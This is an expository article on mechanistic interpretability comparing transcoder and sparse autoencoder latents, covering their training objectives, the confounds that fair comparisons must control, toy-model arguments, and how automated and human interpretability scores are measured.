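# Interpretability of transcoder latents compared with sparse autoencoder latents

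## The two kinds of dictionary and what a comparison must hold equal

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are tools of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computation. Both take the dense lists of numbers that a language model computes as it reads a text (its activations) and represent each list with a handful of active units out of many thousands. Researchers call these units latents, or features, and try to read each one as a concept, such as Polish surnames or semicolons inside academic citations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to reproduce an activation from that same activation, while a transcoder learns to predict the output of one component of the model from that component's input. Since 2024 several groups have tested whether transcoder latents are easier for people to understand, and their results depend a good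 deal on which SAE they compared against and what else they let vary.

### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it:

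x_mid = x_pre + Attention(x_pre)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

This running vector is the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier parts have added. (The Pythia models, which turn up in these comparisons, run the two parts side by side, so their MLPs read x_pre instead of x_mid.) The MLP itself has one hidden layer:

MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

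The matrix W₁ maps the vector to a wider one. The function σ is a simple nonlinearity such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and W₂ maps the result back to the width of the stream. Each entry of the wide vector after σ is a neuron. Because σ acts on each neuron separately, neurons look like the natural units for interpreting an MLP.

In practice many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Brian Chen and Chris Olah, in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), found a neuron in a one-layer model that responded mainly to "it's", to "and/", and to "many of" or "some of", even though they had trained the model to keep its neurons silent most of the time. The usual explanation is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so it gives them directions that are only nearly at right angles, and each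 neuron helps represent many concepts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, stress that this is still a hypothesis for large models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can arise even when there are enough neurons for every concept, nor do readable latents, since dictionaries can find them where there is no superposition.

A sparse dictionary rests on the assumption that each activation is roughly the sum of a few directions from a large set. If this holds, one can try to learn the set. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda give a made-up example in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. In "Sally threw the ball to me", the activation on "me" might split into a direction for personal pronouns, one for indirect objects and one for playing sports. The dictionary needs to be wide enough for each concept to have its own latent,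 and sparse enough that it cannot use thousands of latents to describe every activation.

### One form, two targets

In their basic version, SAEs and transcoders have the same two steps:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is an activation of width d, and z holds the latents, usually far more than d of them. Row i of W_enc is the encoder vector of latent i, which decides when the latent fires and how strongly. Column i of W_dec is its decoder vector, the thing it writes when it fires. *Cross-Layer TopK*, a 2026 paper on training such dictionaries, places both methods in one family whose members *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) distinguishes only by their inputs and outputs. The difference shows in the first term of the training loss:

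SAE loss = ‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Transcoder loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises error and the second penalises activity among the latents, with λ setting the exchange rate between them.

Both kinds of dictionary rely mainly on sparsity to rule out trivial solutions. Without a limit on latent activity, an SAE could copy its input using two latents per dimension, one for positive values and one for negative, and a transcoder of a ReLU MLP could copy the MLP's own neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) point out in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that an MLP with all but its k most active neurons switched off can itself count as a narrow transcoder.

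The change of target also changes what a latent is. An SAE latent detects a feature in an activation and helps reconstruct that same activation, while a transcoder latent detects a feature in the MLP's input and contributes to its output. In GPT2-small, Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoder latents that fire on years within a certain range and raise the model's odds of naming a later year next. Interpreting such a latent involves both its trigger and its effect, but a rater who sees only the passages where it fires is judging only the trigger.

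A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path around the latents:

output = W_dec z + W_skip x + b_dec

The matrix W_skip can model the linear part of the MLP's behaviour, leaving the rest to the latents. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) initialises W_skip to zero, so its skip transcoders begin training as constant functions, as ordinary transcoders do. W_skip adds d² weights and lowers the reconstruction error without activating any latents. If a skip transcoder reconstructs better than an SAE with the same number of active latents, some of the improvement may therefore come from W_skip rather than from the latents being interpreted.

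Li, Marks and Mueller offered an early sketch of transcoders, called "MLP stretchers", in a code library in 2023. Templeton, Batson, Jermyn and Olah sketched the idea in a January 2024 note from Anthropic, which proposed predicting later activations from earlier ones. They found readable latents but could not yet tell whether these were better or worse than an SAE's. Dunefsky and colleagues ran the first full test of transcoders later in 2024, on three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

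The main appeal of transcoders was circuit analysis rather than cleaner latents. Circuit analysis traces how latents in one layer feed latents in the next. With transcoders, the strength of a connection between two latents is the product of the earlier latent's activation on the given text and a fixed number, the dot product of its decoder vector with the later latent's encoder vector. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, there is no such fixed number, because the MLP's response changes with the input. So when Dunefsky and colleagues compared interpretability, they were mostly checking that transcoder latents were no less interpretable than SAE latents, which is a lower bar than showing that they were more interpretable.

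### How the dictionaries stay sparse

Researchers want a low L0, the average number of latents active per token. Gradient descent cannot minimize L0 directly, because tiny changes to the weights do not change the count, so its gradient is zero. Researchers commonly use three substitutes.

The L1 penalty in the losses above grows with the summed size of the activations. Training can lower it without changing the output by making every activation smaller and every decoder vector longer. Trainers usually prevent this by fixing the decoder vectors at length one. Shrinkage is harder to avoid. The penalty discourages a latent from firing strongly even when its concept is plainly present, so latents fire more weakly than they should.

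TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each token, so the designer chooses L0 in advance. BatchTopK, a variant, keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, with an average of k per token, so a difficult token can use more latents than an easy one. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, leaves values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. This avoids penalizing latents for activating strongly, but learning the thresholds requires an approximate gradient and more tuning than TopK does.

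The L1-trained SAE now serves mainly as a baseline, and Barez and colleagues warn that outscoring it partly reflects the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty rather than the quality of the new dictionary. A TopK transcoder's higher score than an L1 SAE is therefore weak evidence about transcoders.

### Where the SAE sits

The component a transcoder imitates determines where the transcoder is placed. An SAE can be trained on any activation, and there are three obvious candidates near an MLP.

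| Dictionary | Reads | Must produce | In common with the layer's transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | MLP input | MLP output | |
| MLP-input SAE | MLP input | MLP input | What the encoder reads |
| MLP-output SAE | MLP output | MLP output | The target |
| Residual SAE | Residual stream, usually after the layer | The same | Neither |

An MLP-input SAE suits a comparison of when latents fire, because firing depends only on the encoder and both encoders read the same vector. Dunefsky and colleagues chose this SAE for their blind human ratings for that reason. But the SAE is trained to reconstruct the whole vector, including information that this MLP ignores but a later layer uses. The transcoder is trained only to predict the MLP's output, so representing that information doesn't help it. If the transcoder's latents were easier to interpret, the reason could be that it had learned better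 directions or that it had left out some messy content.

A transcoder's errors can be compared with those of an MLP-output SAE because both dictionaries reconstruct the same vector. A common measure is variance explained, the share of the target's variation that the dictionary reproduces. Another is the loss increase, which is how much worse the model predicts the next token, over a large sample of text, when the dictionary's output replaces the real MLP output. Neither measure allows a clean comparison with an MLP-input SAE, which reconstructs a different vector, because explaining 90% of the variance can be harder for one vector than for another. However, the MLP-output SAE and the transcoder have different inputs. The SAE receives the MLP output and only has to compress it, while the transcoder also has to compute that output from the MLP input.

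Dunefsky and colleagues used the MLP-input SAE for the human ratings and MLP-output SAEs for the curves of loss against sparsity. Each choice is reasonable, but the interpretability ratings and the fidelity curves come from different dictionaries, so the two results can't be combined to assess any one SAE.

A residual SAE is the loosest match for a transcoder. Its target contains the MLP's output, but also the token's starting vector and the output of every earlier attention and MLP layer. If its latents differ in interpretability from a transcoder's, the cause may be the training objective or the content being reconstructed. The comparison is still useful to the many researchers who work with residual SAEs and want to know whether to switch, but it is weaker evidence on whether predicting the MLP's output makes latents clearer.

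### What else must be equal

Once the placement is settled, a test of the training target alone would also hold fixed the model, layer, training data, dictionary width, L0, sparsity method, tuning effort, and method of choosing latents to judge.

A comparison must first hold the model and layer equal, because latents vary with depth whatever the method. When Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries on an eight-layer model, the final layer's latents fired in simple situations, often on single tokens, while the more abstract latents seemed to be concentrated in layers 4 to 6. A transcoder from the middle of a model would look more sophisticated than an SAE from the end for that reason alone. The content and amount of training text also matter. A dictionary trained on text without Hebrew is unlikely to learn a latent for Hebrew, and one trained on ten times as much text has had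 longer to converge.

As a dictionary gets wider, one latent often splits into several narrower ones. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for "bank" that splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks, though they note that splitting can also leave latents that merely detect the word. Studies use very different widths. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 latents each, while a controlled comparison from the same year used 8,192.

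A transcoder and a sparse autoencoder trained with the same λ can have quite different numbers of active latents (L0), because their losses weigh λ against errors on different tasks. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore trained several dictionaries of each kind at different values of λ and compared whole curves of loss against L0. TopK makes matching simpler, since equal k means equal sparsity. Even then, two dictionaries with equal L0 can differ in how faithfully they reproduce their target, and matching them on fidelity instead generally leaves L0 unequal. Because no setting makes everything equal, there is a good argument for reporting the whole curve.

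Tuning is the condition that can most easily look equal when it isn't. Dunefsky and colleagues searched for a good learning rate for transcoders, then reused it for the SAEs because they had limited computing power. They acknowledge that it may not have been the best rate for SAEs. Identical settings can still favor one method, because a setting that suits one loss may not suit the other. Giving each method an equal search budget would be fairer.

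The choice of which latents to judge can change a dictionary's score. Testers can draw latents uniformly at random or weight them by how often they fire. Uniform sampling describes the typical latent in the dictionary, while weighting by frequency describes the typical activation a researcher will meet when reading a text. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* reports its scores both ways. Testers must also decide how to treat latents that almost never fire, and which passages to show for the rest. In Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that ordinary MLP neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents when judged only on their strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range of activation strengths. A comparison of SAEs and transcoders that shows raters only the top examples could similarly miss a real difference.

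Two studies from 2026 come close to changing only the target. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained an MLP-output SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer of a five-layer model of children's stories, both with 8,192 latents, TopK with k = 8 and identical hyperparameters. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares transcoders with MLP-output SAEs in an image generator, at three depths and separately for the image and text streams, using the same architecture and training setup and matched L0. Both studies control most of these conditions better than the 2024 one, but they use models that differ substantially from an ordinary large language model.

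Two SAEs trained with identical settings except for the random seed often share fewer than half their latents, according to Barez and colleagues, who add that few published comparisons have accounted for this. A difference between one SAE and one transcoder therefore means little unless it is larger than the difference between two SAEs that vary only in seed.

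## Theoretical reasons to expect cleaner latents, or not

The argument for transcoders is that their training loss rules out some latents that an SAE's loss allows. An SAE can lower its error with any set of directions that describes the activations compactly, whether or not the model uses those directions. A transcoder has to predict the MLP's output from its input, so a direction helps only if it predicts part of that output. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes this as a move from modelling representation to modelling computation. Korznikov and colleagues argue that an SAE can reach a low error with latents that are geometrically convenient but match nothing in the mechanism, and that imitating the MLP across its whole range of inputs rules out such solutions.

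Another, simpler argument is that a transcoder's encoder reads the MLP's input, which contains the cause of whatever the MLP writes, while an MLP-output SAE reads only the result. This argument and the previous one are often made together, but they predict different things.

### Different causes, same output

Take an MLP with three hidden units and an input with three coordinates. Let e1 be the direction for French text, e2 for a quotation and e3 for the name of a river. Each unit reads one of these directions:

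- the French unit writes (1,0,0)
- the quotation unit writes (0,1,0)
- the river unit writes (1,1,0)

A French quotation gives the input (1,1,0). The French and quotation units fire, and their outputs add up to (1,1,0). A river name gives the input (0,0,1). Only the river unit fires, but its output is also (1,1,0). An MLP-output SAE computes its latents from the output, so it must give both inputs the same code. Whichever latents it uses fire on both French quotations and river names, so a rater reading the passages would call them polysemantic. A transcoder with one latent per hidden unit reproduces the MLP exactly and uses different latents for the two inputs.

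This argument counts only against the MLP-output SAE. An MLP-input SAE receives (1,1,0) in one case and (0,0,1) in the other, so it can separate them as easily as a transcoder can. A residual SAE placed after the layer can too, because the layer adds the MLP's output to its input, which gives (2,2,0) for the French quotation and (1,1,1) for the river. Dunefsky and colleagues used an MLP-input SAE for their blind ratings, so this argument predicts no advantage for the transcoder in that comparison. Identical outputs must also be rare when outputs have thousands of coordinates, although nearly identical ones may be enough to confuse a simple encoder.

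Nor does the training loss guarantee that the transcoder will use its ability to separate the cases. Suppose the training text contains French alone, quotations alone, French quotations, river names alone, and passages with none of these. Writing x1, x2 and x3 for the three input coordinates, a transcoder could then learn:

- ReLU(x1 − x2), which writes (1,0,0)
- ReLU(x2 − x1), which writes (0,1,0)
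- ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2x3 − 1), which writes (1,1,0)

This always gives the correct output and never has more than one latent active. The dictionary that copies the MLP's units needs two for a French quotation, so sparsity favours the shortcut. But the last latent in the list fires on both French quotations and river names, the same mixture the SAE produced. Only a wider range of text reveals the shortcut's error. If a river name appears in French prose, the input is (1,0,1), the MLP outputs (2,1,0), and the shortcut outputs (3,2,0). The functional argument therefore depends on how many combinations of concepts the training text covers.

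### One output, split by cause

An SAE can also have the simpler dictionary. Let a be 1 when a sentence has a plural subject and 0 otherwise, and let b do the same for a plural verb. Suppose the MLP writes a direction v when exactly one of them is present:

MLP(a, b) = [ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)] v

The output is either zero or v, so an MLP-output SAE needs one latent, which fires when subject and verb disagree. A transcoder needs two, one for a plural subject with a singular verb and one for a singular subject with a plural verb. To see why one is not enough, write the quantity that a single latent passes through its ReLU as f(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b + c. Then

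f(1,0) + f(0,1) = f(1,1) + f(0,0)

because both sides equal w₁ + w₂ + 2c. If the latent fires on both kinds of disagreement, the left side is positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the latent also fires on some sentences where subject and verb agree.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) call this the parallelogram constraint. They encountered it while studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A latent that fires on 1+4 and on 2+3 must also fire on 1+3 or on 2+4, so no latent can detect "the sum is 5" from the two numbers without an intermediate step. For 36+59 they found what they call lookup-table latents, including one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which feeds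 later latents for sums ending in 5. The constraint also holds for JumpReLU latents, with the learned threshold in place of zero. TopK loosens it a little, since a latent can also be inactive because others are stronger.

The model's own neurons also apply a nonlinearity to a sum of inputs, and Ameisen and colleagues trace the lookup latents to this shared design. Splitting by cause can therefore accurately describe how the model works. It makes the latents cleaner when the causes don't belong together, as in "either a French quotation or a river". But "subject and verb disagree" is already a good concept, and the transcoder breaks it into two narrower ones. A rater who sees only the passages where a latent fires would probably accept the transcoder's latents in both cases, which is a reason to expect transcoders to do well against MLP-output SAEs on that kind of test. Someone who wants to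 know whether the model has detected a grammatical error would still have to find two latents and combine them.

### The right output by the wrong mechanism

Olah gives the main objection to the functional argument, using almost the same function as the grammar example. The toy model computes the absolute value of each input coordinate, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and transcoders trained on it normally recover those two ReLU units for each coordinate. Olah then changed the training data so that about 5% of it consisted of copies of a single point p, with 1 in its first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra latent that fires on p and outputs p, and the latents for those three coordinates shifted so that they no longer fired on p.

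The absolute-value function handles the repeated point p like any other input. The transcoder memorised p because doing so takes one active latent instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Training favours the French-quotation shortcut for the same reason. In Olah's scans, the amount of memorisation depended on the product of how often p was repeated and the weight of the sparsity penalty.

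Training text is full of repeated material such as software licences. A transcoder latent that fires on one licence notice would be very easy to label, but it might correspond to nothing in the MLP. Training also rewards SAEs for memorising repeated text, so this doesn't predict which method's latents will look more readable. But a readable licence latent in a transcoder may misdescribe how the MLP computes its output, while one in an SAE is still a fair description of what the activations contain.

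Olah notes that a transcoder has little room to learn a different algorithm from the real MLP's, because it must reproduce the MLP's output after a single nonlinearity. Cross-layer transcoders have more room, and *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a Boolean toy model in which they replace multi-step circuits with sums of one-step circuits that together produce the same outputs.

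One way to check the mechanism is to compare Jacobians. A function's Jacobian is a matrix showing how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes slightly. Two functions can agree on every text in a sample and still have different Jacobians on those texts. When Olah added a penalty for mismatched Jacobians, the memorised latent disappeared, although some of the others stayed slightly rotated. Olah presents all this as preliminary work, of the kind shared at a lab meeting.

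Shabalin and Piotrowski compared a transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's in Gemma 3 4B. At layer 22, the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Neuron features, the latents whose encoder and decoder both closely match one MLP neuron's, accounted for nearly all of that similarity. The remaining latents together reached only about 0.05. This weakens the claim that a transcoder's latents must track what the MLP computes, since most of them appear not to, at least by this measure.

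Some mismatch is expected, though. Olah reasons that if a concept is spread over ten neurons, the Jacobian will have one large component for the concept and nine small ones that reflect the neurons' other functions. A good transcoder should leave out the small ones. That could explain a similarity well below 1, but it is harder to see how it would explain 0.05.

### How much the encoder matters

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) studies what an SAE loses by encoding with only one matrix and a simple nonlinearity. Sparse coding instead runs a separate optimisation for every activation to find the best sparse code. An SAE *amortises* that work by learning one function that produces codes immediately. The amortisation gap is the difference between the SAE's codes and the best available codes.

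Their theorem concerns N possible concepts, at most K of which are active at once (K ≥ 2), compressed linearly into M dimensions, where K log(N/K) ≤ M < N. If the compression meets a standard condition for preserving distances, a slow method can recover the active concepts, but an encoder of the SAE's form cannot always do so. The encoder multiplies an M-dimensional vector by a matrix, so the N numbers this produces always lie in an M-dimensional subspace, and applying a nonlinearity to each number separately cannot correct all of them. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes a similar view of the near-linear encoder. It adds that even a perfect encoder needs a dictionary whose directions are distinct enough to make the code unique, and that little is known about whether SAEs learn such dictionaries.

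O'Neill and colleagues then tried three encoders on the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-2 small. Each learned 16,896 latents from 406 million tokens, with the same learning rate and L1 penalty. GPT-4o wrote explanations for 500 randomly chosen latents per encoder, based on the ten tokens where each latent fired most strongly and the output tokens it promoted or suppressed. A second copy of GPT-4o used each explanation to predict which new passages made the latent fire. Its F1 score combines the share of its picks that were correct with the share of firing passages it found.

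| Encoder | Median F1 | L0 | Normalised error | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear + ReLU (ordinary SAE) | about 0.6 | 35.7 | 0.061 | 11% |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 0.83 | 31.1 | 0.055 | 22% |
| Sparse coding | about 0.6 | about 18.6 | 0.070 | none |

The ordinary SAE and the MLP-encoder version have the same target and the same kind of decoder, but their medians differ by 0.23. If changing the encoder can make that much difference, a gap between an SAE and a transcoder could easily come from their encoders rather than from training the transcoder to predict the MLP's output.

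There are reasons to be careful about the size of the effect. With equal numbers of firing and silent passages, a judge that always answered "yes" would get an F1 of 0.67, so 0.6 is a poor score for the baseline. The paper's significance test is also unreliable, because the reported Kruskal–Wallis statistic is 1,856 and the maximum possible for 1,500 latents is 1,499. Sparse coding, which should close the amortisation gap, scored no better than the SAE. O'Neill and colleagues attribute that to poor training but don't explain the MLP encoder's advantage. The MLP encoder may have inferred the codes better. It may also have computed tidy categories that GPT-2 never uses, which is the traditional worry about powerful encoders.

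A hidden unit in a ReLU MLP computes ReLU(w·x + b), the same function as a ReLU transcoder latent, so the transcoder's simple encoder is expressive enough to copy the MLP's units. An MLP-output SAE instead has to recover the units' separate contributions from their sum, which is the problem the theorem is about. The match between latents and units is looser in the gated MLPs that many current models use, where each neuron multiplies two values computed from the input. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that a strongly active gated neuron still responds mainly to one direction, the sum or difference of its two input weight vectors.

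Korznikov and colleagues found that a transcoder recovered the units of a specially built model better than an MLP-output SAE did. They credit the transcoder's objective, noting that the transcoder had the harder task and that the SAE's assumptions held exactly. Every MLP output in that model is a sum of at most eight vectors from a fixed set of 8,192, which the SAE's decoder could have stored. But the SAE also needed an encoder that could tell which of those vectors were present, so a weak encoder may partly explain its worse recovery. Training the same SAE with a stronger encoder would help distinguish these explanations.

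### The linear part of an MLP

A sparse transcoder has a limitation of its own. Within a small region of input space where the same neurons stay active, a ReLU MLP is just a linear map (plus a constant), and that map can have high rank, meaning that it passes on changes in many independent directions. A transcoder's local map is a sum with one term per active latent:

J_TC = Σ (decoder vector of i)(encoder vector of i)ᵀ, over the active latents i

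The rank of a transcoder's local map, J_TC, cannot exceed the number of active latents. In a model of width 2,048 with 64 latents active, the transcoder can respond to changes in at most 64 directions at once. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) proposed the skip transcoder, which does not have this limit. Its local map is W_skip + J_TC, which can have full rank however few latents are active.

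Without the skip path, the latents have to approximate the linear part themselves. If the MLP's input is a sum of a few concept directions, each latent can detect one concept and write the linear map's output for it. Such latents may be quite easy to interpret, but they use up the sparsity budget on work that one matrix could do. If the input is less sparse, the transcoder will probably learn latents that fire on a large share of tokens to track some broad trend, and those are hard to label. A skip path could handle the linear part in both cases, leaving the latents to represent what the MLP does nonlinearly.

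The skip connection may not make latents easier to interpret. Once W_skip carries part of the output, a latent's decoder vector represents a correction to the linear prediction, which might be harder to understand than a direct contribution. W_skip is also dense, and no one reads it as a list of concepts. Circuit analysis is still possible because the connection from an earlier latent to a later one through W_skip is a fixed number, but there are more paths to follow.

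It is also unclear how much the linear part matters to the model's behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced MLPs with their own most active neurons plus a trained linear correction. Extra terms, including a skip connection from the layer's input, lowered the reconstruction error but didn't bring the model's predictions any closer to the original's. If the same holds for transcoders, a skip path could improve variance explained while adding little that anyone needs to understand. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* notes that plain transcoders sometimes reconstruct worse than SAEs, and that the skip connection fixes this without lowering interpretability scores.

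### Predictions

The two arguments for transcoders lead to different predictions about the MLP-input SAE. If latents are clearer because they are computed from the MLP's input, a transcoder and an MLP-input SAE should get similar interpretability ratings, and both should beat an MLP-output SAE. If they are clearer because they have to predict the MLP's output, the transcoder should beat both SAEs. Comparing a transcoder with only an MLP-output SAE cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

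If transcoder latents are not only readable but also track the MLP's own units, a transcoder should recover those units where researchers know them, retraining with a new random seed should produce mostly the same latents, and the latents' Jacobian should resemble the MLP's. If the latents score high on readability but fail these tests, that would fit Olah's picture of tidy latents that the model doesn't have. If his toy model is right, removing duplicated passages from the training text or relaxing the sparsity penalty should also make some of those latents disappear.

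If transcoders split latents by cause, a transcoder should have more groups of latents with nearly parallel decoder vectors but different triggers than an MLP-output SAE of the same width. If SAEs do worse because their encoders are too simple, giving an MLP-output SAE a stronger encoder should narrow the gap. If the linear part of the MLP makes latents harder to interpret, a skip transcoder should have fewer latents that fire on a large share of tokens, and higher interpretability scores, than a plain transcoder with the same L0. Better reconstruction with unchanged scores would mean that the computation moved to the skip path was not what made the latents hard to interpret.

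## How the interpretability of a latent is scored

Most of these predictions depend on measuring how readable latents are. A dictionary can have hundreds of thousands of latents, and people can read only a few dozen, so researchers leave most of the rating to language models. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) began this at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where they had GPT-4 describe GPT-2's neurons and then tested the descriptions. Automated scoring usually still works this way. One language model (the explainer) writes a sentence about each latent, and another (the scorer) tests it on new text. Some newer tests use example passages instead of a written sentence.

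| Test | What the judge has to do | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Decide whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the highlighted tokens are the ones where it fires | 0.5 |
| Simulation | Predict how strongly it fires on each token | 0 (a correlation) |
| Sort | Match a passage to one of two latents | 50% |
| Contrastive | Choose which of two similar sentences makes it fire | 50% |
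| Intruder detection | Find the one passage in five where it doesn't fire | 20% |
| Example embedding | No judge: a small model measures how similar the passages are | 0.5 |

### Writing and testing an explanation

The first step is to run the model and its dictionary over a large sample of text and record where each latent fires. In their comparison of transcoders with MLP-output SAEs, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose used 10 million tokens. For each latent, they gave Llama 3.1 70B forty excerpts of 32 tokens, four from each tenth of the latent's activations ranked by strength, and highlighted the tokens where it fired. Excerpts this short suit most latents, but probably not those that track something over a longer stretch of text. The pipeline came from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), whose prompt includes a sample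 case with the highlighted phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the explanation "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment".

In detection, the scorer reads the explanation and a batch of new passages and marks each passage 1 or 0. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose tested each latent on 50 passages where it fires, again spread over the ten strength levels, and 50 where it doesn't.

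A 2024 post on automated scoring by the research group EleutherAI discusses a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". In an invented test, this latent fires in five passages, three with "don't stop" and two with "won't stop", and is silent in five others, two of which mention a bus stop. If the explanation is "the word 'stop'", the scorer marks all five firing passages and the two about bus stops. It is right about 8 of the 10 passages, an accuracy of 0.8. Its precision (the share of marked passages where the latent fires) is 5/7, its recall (the share of firing passages it marks) is 1, and its F1 score is 0.83. If the explanation is "'stop' after 'don't'", the scorer marks three of the firing passages and none of the silent ones. Accuracy is again 0.8, but precision is 1, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.75. Some papers report accuracy, while others report F1 or another summary, so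 their scores are not interchangeable.

Fuzzing tests an explanation on individual tokens. The scorer sees passages with some tokens highlighted and decides whether the highlights fit the explanation. EleutherAI made wrong examples by highlighting the usual number of tokens, but choosing them at random from those where the latent was inactive. They used 50 correct and 20 wrong examples per latent, so a scorer that always answered "yes" would be right 71% of the time. They therefore averaged the accuracy on the two groups, which gives that scorer 50%. When they read examples by hand, they found the scorer was very poor at spotting wrong highlights.

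In simulation, the method Bills and colleagues introduced, a model uses the explanation to predict the latent's strength at every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real strengths. Correlation ignores scale, so predicting 0, 1 and 5 for real strengths of 0, 2 and 10 earns a perfect 1. Researchers usually simulate only passages where the latent fires, so an explanation that is too broad can still score very well, as "the word 'stop'" would in the example above. Simulation is also expensive. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 3.1 70B would cost about $590 by detection and $18,700 by token-by-token simulation.

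These methods can give very different scores to the same explanation. For one latent in Gemma 2 9B, the explanation "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could recognise a highlighted link but couldn't predict which part of the link made the latent fire. Another latent's explanation, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, since nearly every passage contains such a verb.

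As a baseline, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues scored random explanations and got a median of 0.51 on both detection and fuzzing. An SAE with random weights got 0.54 on detection and 0.55 on fuzzing, while a trained SAE with 131,000 latents got 0.74 and 0.76. The scores therefore respond to training, but their useful range is narrower than 0 to 1 because even random explanations score about 0.5.

### Tests without a written explanation

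A latent can get a low detection score because it is incoherent, because the explainer missed a clear pattern, or because the scorer misapplied a good explanation. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) object to conflating these causes. They also question whether a latent's meaning must fit in a sentence for the latent to be interpretable. They consider it enough that a person can look at examples and predict where the latent will fire.

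Researchers at Anthropic had already described two tests of this kind in August 2024. In one, the sort evaluation, Claude sees the passages that most strongly activate each of two latents, then decides which of the two a new passage activates. If a latent's strongest examples don't help Claude recognise its other examples, the latent is probably polysemantic. The difficulty of the test depends heavily on which latents are paired. Two random latents are likely to differ in topic, so Claude can succeed with a vague idea of each, but it needs a more precise idea to distinguish latents for neighbouring concepts.

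The contrastive evaluation starts from a list of concepts such as photosynthesis, sarcasm and the number 7. For each concept, a language model writes one sentence that involves it and another that is as similar as possible but doesn't. The researchers find latents that fire on only one of the two sentences, show Claude the examples that activate each latent most strongly, and ask it which sentence the latent fired on. They designed the test after finding, for example, that a latent that appeared to represent flowers could fire on a description of one flower and not another. They report the share of correct answers, both unweighted and with more weight given to strong activations.

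The Anthropic team decided which evaluations to trust by checking whether scores rose as SAE training loss fell, since they were already confident that a lower loss meant better latents. This check is reasonable for SAEs of one kind, but less so for comparing SAEs with transcoders, because their losses measure errors on different targets. The team also thought their tests were too coarse to distinguish among the better SAE variants. Ameisen and colleagues later used both tests to compare cross-layer transcoders, single-layer transcoders and neurons.

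Paulo and Belrose's main test is intruder detection. The judge sees five 32-token passages, four that activate the latent and one intruder that doesn't, and has to pick out the intruder. The four activating passages all come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range. The intruder is drawn from passages that activate other latents. It has about as many highlighted tokens as the other four passages, but its highlighted tokens are chosen at random.

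Their other method, example embedding, replaces the judge with a 22-million-parameter model that turns each passage into a vector. For a passage q where the latent fires, they compute

Δ = (average similarity of q to other firing passages) − (average similarity of q to silent passages)

They do the reverse for a passage that does not activate the latent, and score how well these differences separate the two groups. This method is very fast, but the small model processes the passage as a whole and largely fails to capture which token activated the latent.

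### Agreement with people

Paulo and Belrose tested intruder detection on 56 latents from four MLP-output SAEs, each trained on a different layer of the small open model SmolLM2 135M. They judged the passages themselves, seeing 10 to 20 sets per latent in mixed order. Their accuracy averaged 65%, rising to 78% for the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

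They then gave the same task to several language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each latent correlated with human accuracy at 0.84. On a smaller group of 40 latents, with only three to five sets each, the correlation between two people was 0.87, and Claude's correlations with them were 0.86 and 0.69. Llama 3.1 8B did poorly, with 27% accuracy and a correlation of 0.64. On the 56 latents, the correlation with human intruder accuracy was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.50 for detection and 0.48 for example embedding.

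Claude's advantage comes partly from doing the same task as the people. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues used a different task, in which people rated from 1 to 4 how well an explanation fitted the highlighted tokens in a passage. Across 81 explanations, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing may have had the highest correlation again because it resembles the task people did.

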